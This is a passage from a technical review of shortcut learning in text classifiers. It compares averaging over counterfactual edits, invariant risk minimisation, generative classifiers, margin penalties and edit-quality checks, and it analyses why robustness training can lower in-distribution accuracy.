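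A classifier can rank examples well and still mislabel many of them. For the mathematics models fine-tuned on the label alone, averaging gave only 52.1% accuracy on the reversed test, compared with 71.5% after balanced training. The averaged probabilities kept some of the correct ranking but often fell on the wrong side of the 50% threshold. A developer with a few labelled examples could try moving that threshold.

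Averaging also helped models that had not been fine-tuned on these tasks. In mathematics, their AUROC on the reversed test was 0.11 before averaging, so they already tended to agree with the user's stated opinion. Averaging raised it to 0.61. On the biographies, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

The method doesn't need the model's parameters or training data, but the estimated weights require the probabilities the model gives each word. The developer can also keep the original accuracy by switching the method off wherever the shortcut still holds, which is impossible after retraining. However, someone has to know the shortcut and all its values, every incoming text needs several edits and predictions, and a bad edit affects a live decision.

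### Methods that need no edits

A developer may not need edits. On clinical notes from another institution, simple reweighting came within two points of caregiver edits. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the penalty that Fan and colleagues combined with edits, can also use ordinary training data if the data are divided into parts where the shortcut differs in strength.

Grunenwald and colleagues compared IRM with standard training on three datasets, each with three ways of creating a shortcut. In all nine cases, IRM lowered in-distribution accuracy, by 2.2 to 11.7 points, and raised accuracy on the reversed test, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. If the shortcut is equally strong in both parts of the data, IRM's penalty cannot detect it. The experiments trained only a final layer on top of a fixed DistilBERT, so the results may not carry over to networks whose parameters are all trained.

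IRM and averaging can be roughly compared on the biographies. On attorneys and paralegals with gender reversed, IRM raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, still below chance. Averaging raised the accuracy of Matton and colleagues' larger models from 38.6% to 86.8% after fine-tuning on the label. The IRM experiment used a much smaller network and deliberately corrupted a quarter of the labels, so these numbers don't show which method is better.

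Generative classifiers instead learn how probable a text is under each label and choose the label that makes the text most probable. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) place a label marker before each training text and train a language model to predict the text word by word. They argue that such a model has to learn everything in the text, so it cannot stop learning once it has found a shortcut.

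Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, found the opposite for text. They argue that a model of the whole text also learns the shortcut as part of what a typical toxic comment looks like, and then assigns exceptions a low probability. Both studies used CivilComments and measured robustness by worst-group accuracy. The table compares their results for models trained from scratch with two of the IRM results, where the robustness test reverses the shortcut.

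| Method and data | In distribution, standard | In distribution, method | Robustness test, standard | Robustness test, method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRM, film plots | 81.2 | 79.0 | 14.7 | 72.8 |
| IRM, news topics | 86.2 | 74.5 | 24.4 | 69.9 |
| Generative, 2025 study | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 61.4 |
| Generative, 2026 study | 91.9 | 90.0 | 42.2 | 36.7 |

Differences in how the studies picked their final models may explain part of the disagreement. Li and colleagues used accuracy averaged equally over toxic and harmless comments, although harmless ones are far more common. Kasa and colleagues used a score that gives the more common label more weight. This choice can matter a great deal. Kasa and colleagues' smallest generative model had 88.6% average accuracy but 0% in the worst group, presumably because it labeled every comment harmless.

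A variant that puts the label after the text and predicts it in a single step did better. At the largest size trained from scratch, it scored 54.0% in the worst group and 92.1% on average, both higher than BERT. But with pre-trained networks, it scored 40.6% in the worst group, compared with 44.8% for BERT. All these worst-group scores are well below the 71.8% that Ravuru and Srivastava reached by retraining BERT's last layer.

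## When accuracy on the original distribution falls

Training on edited examples can lower in-distribution accuracy for four reasons:

- The classifier stops using context that helps on the original distribution.
- Edited texts take the place of originals in the training set.
- Some edits are badly written or have the wrong label.
- Fine-tuning on edits overwrites what the classifier learned from the originals.

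The accuracy lost by discarding useful context is unavoidable only if the classifier must ignore the shortcut completely. A developer can reduce the other losses with more data, better edits or a different training schedule.

### What the context was worth

In the earlier linear model with one label-relevant feature and one shortcut, a classifier that adds the two features has a signal of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. It labels Φ(2/√2) = 92.1% of texts correctly, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A classifier that uses only the label-relevant feature labels Φ(1) = 84.1% correctly. Ignoring the shortcut lowers in-distribution accuracy by 8 points, but when the shortcut is reversed, it raises accuracy from 50% to 84.1%.

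That trade is worthwhile only if the shortcut fails often enough in use. If the shortcut indicates the wrong label for a share $r$ of the texts, the classifier that still relies on it scores 92.1% − 42.1% × $r$, which falls below the other classifier's 84.1% once $r$ exceeds about 19%. If the shortcut is uninformative for those texts rather than misleading, the share has to exceed about half.

The drop in accuracy is not always this large. Suppose a text has two yes-or-no cues, one from the content and one from the context. Each cue points to one of two equally common labels, and their errors are independent.

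| Content cue is right | Context cue is right | Best accuracy with both | Accuracy with content only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| 95% | 90% | 95% | 95% |

When the cues disagree, the best classifier follows the more reliable one. In the top row, the context is more reliable, so ignoring it lowers accuracy by 10 points. In the bottom row, the best classifier already follows the content every time, so ignoring the context doesn't change its accuracy.

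Alavi notes that when the content predicts the label imperfectly, shortcuts carry extra information, and making a classifier robust to them worsens its in-distribution performance. In the bottom row, this affects the classifier's confidence but not its accuracy. With both cues, its confidence is 99.4% when they agree and 67.9% when they disagree. With the content alone, its confidence is always 95%, and its average log loss rises from 0.12 to 0.20. Training minimises that loss, so it puts weight on the context even where the context changes no decision. Several weak context cues can also combine to outweigh a stronger content cue, as genre and lead actor did in the earlier film-review example, where covering one of them lowered accuracy by 5 points.

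No training method can avoid this drop in accuracy if the classifier has to ignore the shortcut. Matton and colleagues define the *optimal shortcut-invariant predictor* as the one with the lowest loss among all predictors whose loss doesn't depend on the relationship between the shortcut and the label. Under their assumptions, this predictor outputs the probability of the label given the label-relevant content. Better edits and more data can bring a shortcut-invariant classifier's loss closer to this minimum, but not below it.

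The loss in accuracy varies between tasks. The models trained on balanced data lost far more accuracy in mathematics than on the biographies. Bad edits can't have caused either loss, because balanced training needs no edits. You can nearly always tell from a job description whether someone is an attorney or a paralegal, but the models often can't tell whether a mathematics solution is correct, so the user's closing remark helped them much more there. A stronger model should lose less accuracy, because it can learn more from the content.

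### When the content is enough

A careful reader can always determine some labels from the content alone, so the context adds no information about them. For these labels, the best classifier for the training distribution ignores the shortcut, but standard training may not find that classifier.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear classifier in the standard way on 1,000 artificial examples with 300 features each. One feature always equaled the label. A second, the shortcut, agreed with the label 90% of the time and had values ten times as large. The other 298 were noise. The classifier fitted every training example, but its accuracy was below 40% on new data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

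The classifier was right on about 90% of the new examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% of those where it didn't. Since the shortcut agrees with the label in 90% of the training distribution, in-distribution accuracy is about 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84%. The content feature alone would give 100%, so removing the shortcut here would raise in-distribution accuracy by about 16 points.

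The reason is the same preference for wide margins that made a single false accept so harmful. Long training moves a linear classifier towards the smallest weights that give every example a margin (the score in favour of the correct label) of at least 1. The shortcut has large values, so a small weight on it produces a large margin. The shortcut fails on a tenth of the examples, but the classifier can use the noise features to memorise those. If there are few such exceptions and many noise features, the classifier can fit every example with smaller weights by using the shortcut and noise than by using the content.

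Puli and colleagues therefore change the loss so that large margins are no longer an advantage. One of their four versions adds a penalty on the size of the score:

$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{-y f(x)}\right) + \lambda f(x)^2$$

Here $y$ is +1 or −1, $f(x)$ is the score and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A classifier that uses the shortcut has larger margins on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label than on examples where it doesn't. The penalty discourages such differences. Puli and colleagues prove that, in their artificial task with fewer features than examples, the only linear classifier with the same margin on every example uses only the content.

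On CivilComments, the four versions raised worst-group accuracy from 60.1% to between 67.8% and 69.9%. Just Train Twice, a method that takes more compute, also reached 69.9%. It trains one classifier, then a second with more weight on the texts the first got wrong. Both results relied on identity labels in the validation data to choose the training settings. Without those labels, the four versions still reached 65.6% to 67.8%, while Just Train Twice fell to 53.4%, below standard training at 60.7%.

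This improvement takes little effort and needs no edits. The main comparison gives only worst-group accuracy, so it doesn't show whether accuracy on the original distribution falls for toxicity. Toxicity also fits the theory poorly, since careful readers often disagree about whether a comment is toxic.

The theory suggests why label-flipping edits can work where reweighting fails. Counting the exceptions more heavily in the loss doesn't change which classifier has the smallest weights, so a linear classifier trained for long enough reaches the same solution. Edits change the data so that, with one edit for every original, the shortcut predicts the wrong label for half of the texts instead of a tenth. The classifier would then have to memorise half of the training set to keep using the shortcut.

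### When context makes up for missing data

Removing a shortcut can also lower accuracy when the shortcut contains no information that the content lacks. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, explain this with a regression example. There are two content features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and the target $y$ and the spurious feature $s$ both follow from them:

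$$y = 2z_1 + 2z_2, \qquad s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$$

The training set is a single example with $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. Training picks the smallest weights that fit it. Without $s$, the model puts a weight of 2 on $z_1$ and predicts $2z_1$. With $s$, it can split the work and put a weight of 1 on each, because the squared weights then add up to 2 instead of 4. Its prediction is

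$$z_1 + s = 2z_1 + \alpha z_2$$

The training data contain no evidence about $z_2$, but a model that uses $s$ still responds to $z_2$ because $s$ depends on it. For a new example with $z_1 = z_2 = 1$, the correct answer is 4 and the model without $s$ predicts 2. The model with $s$ predicts 4 if $\alpha = 2$ but only 1 if $\alpha = -1$. The spurious feature $s$ therefore helps if it depends on $z_2$ in roughly the same way as the target does, and hurts otherwise.

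Khani and Liang also prove that removing the spurious feature can raise or lower the error, depending on the content features, even when the data is balanced so that the spurious feature and the target are independent in both the training and the test data.

This kind of loss shrinks as the training set grows, because the model can then learn the weight of $z_2$ directly. Khani and Liang saw the gap narrow in an image experiment when they added training data.

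For text, Khani and Liang used Wikipedia comments that contain one of 17 identity terms, with 500 labelled comments for training. They trained one classifier on the full comments and another on comments with the identity term replaced by a neutral token, which amounts to a crude label-preserving edit. Masking the terms lowered accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%. They also measured robust accuracy, which counts a comment as correct only if the classifier would label it correctly whichever identity term it contained. This rose from 74.9% to 89.0%.

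Accuracy changed much more on some comments than it did on average. It rose by 19 points on harmless comments containing "gay" but fell by 40 points on toxic comments containing the word. The classifier had evidently relied on the identity term to detect many of the toxic comments, and it had learned too little about insults from 500 training examples to detect those comments any other way.

Unlabelled data can recover some of the loss. In a method called robust self-training, the classifier that uses every word first labels a large set of unlabelled comments. A new classifier, whose input excludes the identity terms, then learns from those labels and the original ones. Its accuracy was 89.6%, which recovered about half of the drop from 90.1%, and changing the identity term still could not affect its predictions.

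Khani and Liang attribute part of the remaining gap to the labels. Some comments are toxic about one group but not about another, so masking the group term removes information that the label depends on. Other labels are doubtful. For example, annotators marked "username is gay" as toxic. The test set has the same faults, so a classifier that correctly stops treating "gay" as an insult loses accuracy on such comments. A small fall in in-distribution accuracy can therefore mean that the classifier has improved.

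### Losing original texts

In size-matched experiments by Kaushik and colleagues (2020), adding edited film reviews to the originals raised BERT's in-distribution accuracy only 39% as much as adding the same number of new reviews did. For SNLI pairs, the figure was only 23%. Some of this shortfall could come from the classifier using less context rather than from having fewer original examples, and a size-matched comparison can't separate the two. If a classifier trained on originals plus edits is less accurate than one trained on the same originals alone, the cause must be something other than a lack of originals.

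Fine-tuning on counterfactual edits in a separate stage can also lower accuracy on the original distribution, even though the classifier has already been trained on every original example. Most of that loss disappeared when Román Jaimes mixed in fresh original examples.

### Poor edits

Bad edits can lower in-distribution accuracy while making a classifier look more robust. Suppose that, in the linear model with two features, every original has a label-flipping edit. In a share $e$ of the edits, however, the editor changes nothing and the label flips anyway. The least-squares weights on the content and the shortcut are then in the ratio 1 to $-e/2$, which gives these accuracies:

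| Share of failed edits | In distribution | Shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| 20% | 81.5 | 86.3 |
| 40% | 78.4 | 88.0 |

In a failed edit, the content and context both still match the old label, but the example is trained with the new one. Least squares fits these examples by giving the shortcut a negative weight, so the classifier treats "horror" as mild evidence of a *positive* review. This improves accuracy on a test set where the shortcut's correlation with the label is reversed, but lowers it on all others. A 40% share of failed edits is realistic for a weak generator such as CORE.

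*Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Rafiuddin, Pavuluri and Sen, 2026) provides the clearest recent comparison of good and bad edits. In aspect-based sentiment analysis, the classifier labels the opinion about one aspect of a product, such as the screen in "The battery is excellent, but the screen is dull." A correct edit reverses the opinion of the screen and keeps the opinion of the battery the same. Simple word swaps often fail. For example, replacing "nice" with "poor" in "The trackpad is nice and smooth" gives "The trackpad is poor and smooth", which is neither clearly positive nor clearly negative.

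Their system, CAVE-ABSA, finds the words that express the opinion about the chosen aspect and rewrites only those, for instance from "lasts all day" to "drains quickly". It then repairs the grammar and keeps an edit only if the opinion about the chosen aspect has flipped, the other opinions have not, and the sentence is fluent, free of contradictions and close to the original in wording and meaning. The table compares it with three simpler editors. All numbers are percentages, and the last two columns give results for a classifier trained on the originals plus the edits.

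| Edits added | Chosen aspect flipped | Other aspects unchanged | Contradictory edits | Accuracy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 87.2 | 62.8 |
| Word list | 76.4 | 61.8 | 46.7 | 86.8 | 64.1 |
| Meaning graph | 66.5 | 67.4 | 32.8 | 86.9 | 65.3 |
| Prompt only | 84.8 | 64.2 | 14.6 | 87.6 | 68.7 |
| CAVE-ABSA | 92.4 | 91.1 | 4.6 | 88.4 | 74.6 |

Methods that made fewer contradictory edits produced better classifiers on both tests. The two methods with the most contradictory edits slightly lowered in-distribution accuracy, while the checked edits raised it by 1.2 points. A rise is plausible because the likely shortcut, the overall tone of the sentence, already causes errors on ordinary reviews that praise one aspect and criticise another.

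Changes of 0.3 or 0.4 points could easily be chance. CAVE-ABSA's results may also partly reflect more training data, since it kept the largest share of its candidate edits (68.9%, against 52.7% for prompting alone). The robustness test was probably built from CAVE-ABSA's own edits, in which case the 11.8-point gain partly reflects training on the same kind of edit.

Checking only that the label had flipped would not have been enough. When Rafiuddin and colleagues removed the check on the other aspects, the share of edits that left those aspects unchanged fell from 91.1% to 69.6%, while the share that flipped the chosen aspect's label rose slightly, from 92.4% to 94.1%.

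Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found smaller effects in *MACRO*, a multilingual study. They had Gemma3-12B, an open language model, edit texts in seven languages until its own prediction changed. They then fine-tuned the model on the originals, with or without the edits, and measured its average accuracy on ordinary test texts. They used two datasets, one of sentences on seven general topics and one of Bible verses on six religious themes.

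| Edits added | General topics | Bible verses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5 | 76.9 |
| Plain prompt | 91.8 | 75.2 |
| Generator trained on good edits | 93.0 | 76.6 |
| Generator trained on good and bad edits (MACRO) | 93.1 | 77.2 |

Adding edits generated with a plain prompt lowered accuracy by 0.7 and 1.7 percentage points (0.8% and 2.2% in relative terms). All the original examples stayed in the training set, so the drop can't be due to edits replacing them. Edits from MACRO did not lower accuracy. MACRO is trained on pairs of edits, one that flips the prediction with few changes and one that does this less well.

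Wrong labels are a likely problem on the Bible verses. An edit entered the training set only if the model itself assigned it the intended label, but before fine-tuning the model labelled only 49% of ordinary verses correctly. On general topics it labelled 88% correctly, and the plain prompt did less damage there. Wrong labels can't be the whole explanation, since the MACRO edits had to pass the same kind of check. The plain prompt also produced more text in the wrong language.

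These differences are close to the smallest the tests can detect. Each language has only about 200 test sentences or 110 test verses, and the seven versions are translations of the same texts. The study didn't measure robustness on this task, so it can't show whether any of the edits reduced the use of shortcuts.

The largest effects appear in *iFlip*, where Wang and colleagues also trained BERT on edits from older methods. One of these, CGG, asks a language model to change the quarter of the words that matter most to the classifier. Another, Causal What-Ifs, has the language model criticise and revise its own edits.

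| Edits added | Edits that changed the prediction | IMDb originals | IMDb human edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 77.9 | 50.1 |
| CGG | 88.5 | 61.4 | 70.8 |
| Causal What-Ifs | 89.0 | 91.9 | 84.5 |

As with the iFlip variants, the success rate poorly predicts how useful the edits are. The two methods changed the classifier's prediction equally often, but accuracy on the original reviews differed by 30 points.

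After training on CGG's edits, the classifier did better on human-edited reviews than on ordinary ones. Failed edits produce the same pattern in the linear model, so the classifier may have learned to associate the context with the opposite label. On AG News, a collection of news articles on four topics, CGG's edits lowered accuracy from 66.9% to 46.3%, while edits from every iFlip variant raised it to at least 77%. The baselines are low, as in the other iFlip experiments, and accuracy would probably change less for a classifier with a higher baseline.

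### Telling the causes apart

When in-distribution accuracy falls, a developer can split the ordinary test set by whether the context points to the correct label. In the example with an 80% content cue and a 90% context cue, the best classifier gets every text right where the context is helpful and none where it is misleading. A classifier that ignores the context gets 80% right in both groups. Ceasing to use the context therefore lowers accuracy where the context is helpful and raises it where the context is misleading.

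Khani and Liang found this pattern with pairs of handwritten digits, where the label is the left digit and the right digit usually matches it. Removing the right digit's value, which the model had received as a separate input, lowered accuracy on matching pairs from 96.6% to 94.8% and raised it on mismatched pairs from 53.4% to 64.1%. If a text classifier's accuracy falls both on texts where the shortcut works and on texts where it misleads, the cause is probably missing originals, poor edits or overwriting. If accuracy ends up higher on the misleading texts, the edits have probably reversed the shortcut.

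Few studies report results in this form, so the causes in the next table are judgements based on how each experiment worked. Each arrow goes from the result without the remedy to the result with it. The robustness tests differ between rows, so only the direction of change is comparable.

| Likely main cause | Study and task | Comparison | Original test | Robustness test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost context | Khani and Liang, toxic comments | Identity terms masked | 90.1 → 89.0 | 74.9 → 89.0 |
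| Lost context | Ravuru and Srivastava, CivilComments | Last layer retrained on balanced groups | 92.6 → 91.0 | 59.0 → 71.8 |
| Displaced originals | Kaushik and colleagues, film reviews | Size-matched | 90.2 → 88.5 | 86.1 → 95.1 |
| Displaced originals | Kaushik and colleagues, SNLI | Size-matched | 77.8 → 73.5 | 44.6 → 64.6 |
| Poor edits | Rafiuddin and colleagues, word list | Added-on | 87.2 → 86.8 | 62.8 → 64.1 |
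| Poor edits | Wang and colleagues, Bible verses, plain prompt | Added-on | 76.9 → 75.2 | – |
| Poor edits | Wang and colleagues, film reviews, CGG | Added-on | 77.9 → 61.4 | 50.1 → 70.8 |
| Wrong labels | Bae and colleagues, SNLI, CORE edits | Added-on | 87.5 → 64.7 | 69.9 → 57.3 |
| Overwriting | Román Jaimes, SNLI | Second stage without fresh originals | 89.4 → 84.1 | 63.5 → 81.0 |
| Little or no fall | Rafiuddin and colleagues, checked edits | Added-on | 87.2 → 88.4 | 62.8 → 74.6 |
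| Little or no fall | Kaushik and colleagues, 19,000 film reviews | Added-on | 93.2 → 93.2 | 88.3 → 93.9 |
| Little or no fall | Bae and colleagues, film reviews, SALAD | Added-on, contrastive loss | 94.1 → 93.8 | 92.3 → 95.9 |
| Little or no fall | Alavi, MNLI, twelve kinds of rewrite | Further training on rewrites | 84.6 → 84.5 | 59.0 → 64.7 |

Every drop in accuracy of more than 5 points in the table comes from poor edits, wrong labels or overwriting, all of which a developer can address. Where lost context is the likely main cause, accuracy falls by less than 2 points.

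That figure would be higher for tasks where the content is harder to read or the shortcut is stronger, as the mathematics solutions show. In the table's natural datasets, the content is usually a good guide to the label, and the shortcut helps with only a minority of texts. A 10-point fall in accuracy on such data is a reason to inspect the edits and the training schedule before accepting the loss as necessary for robustness.
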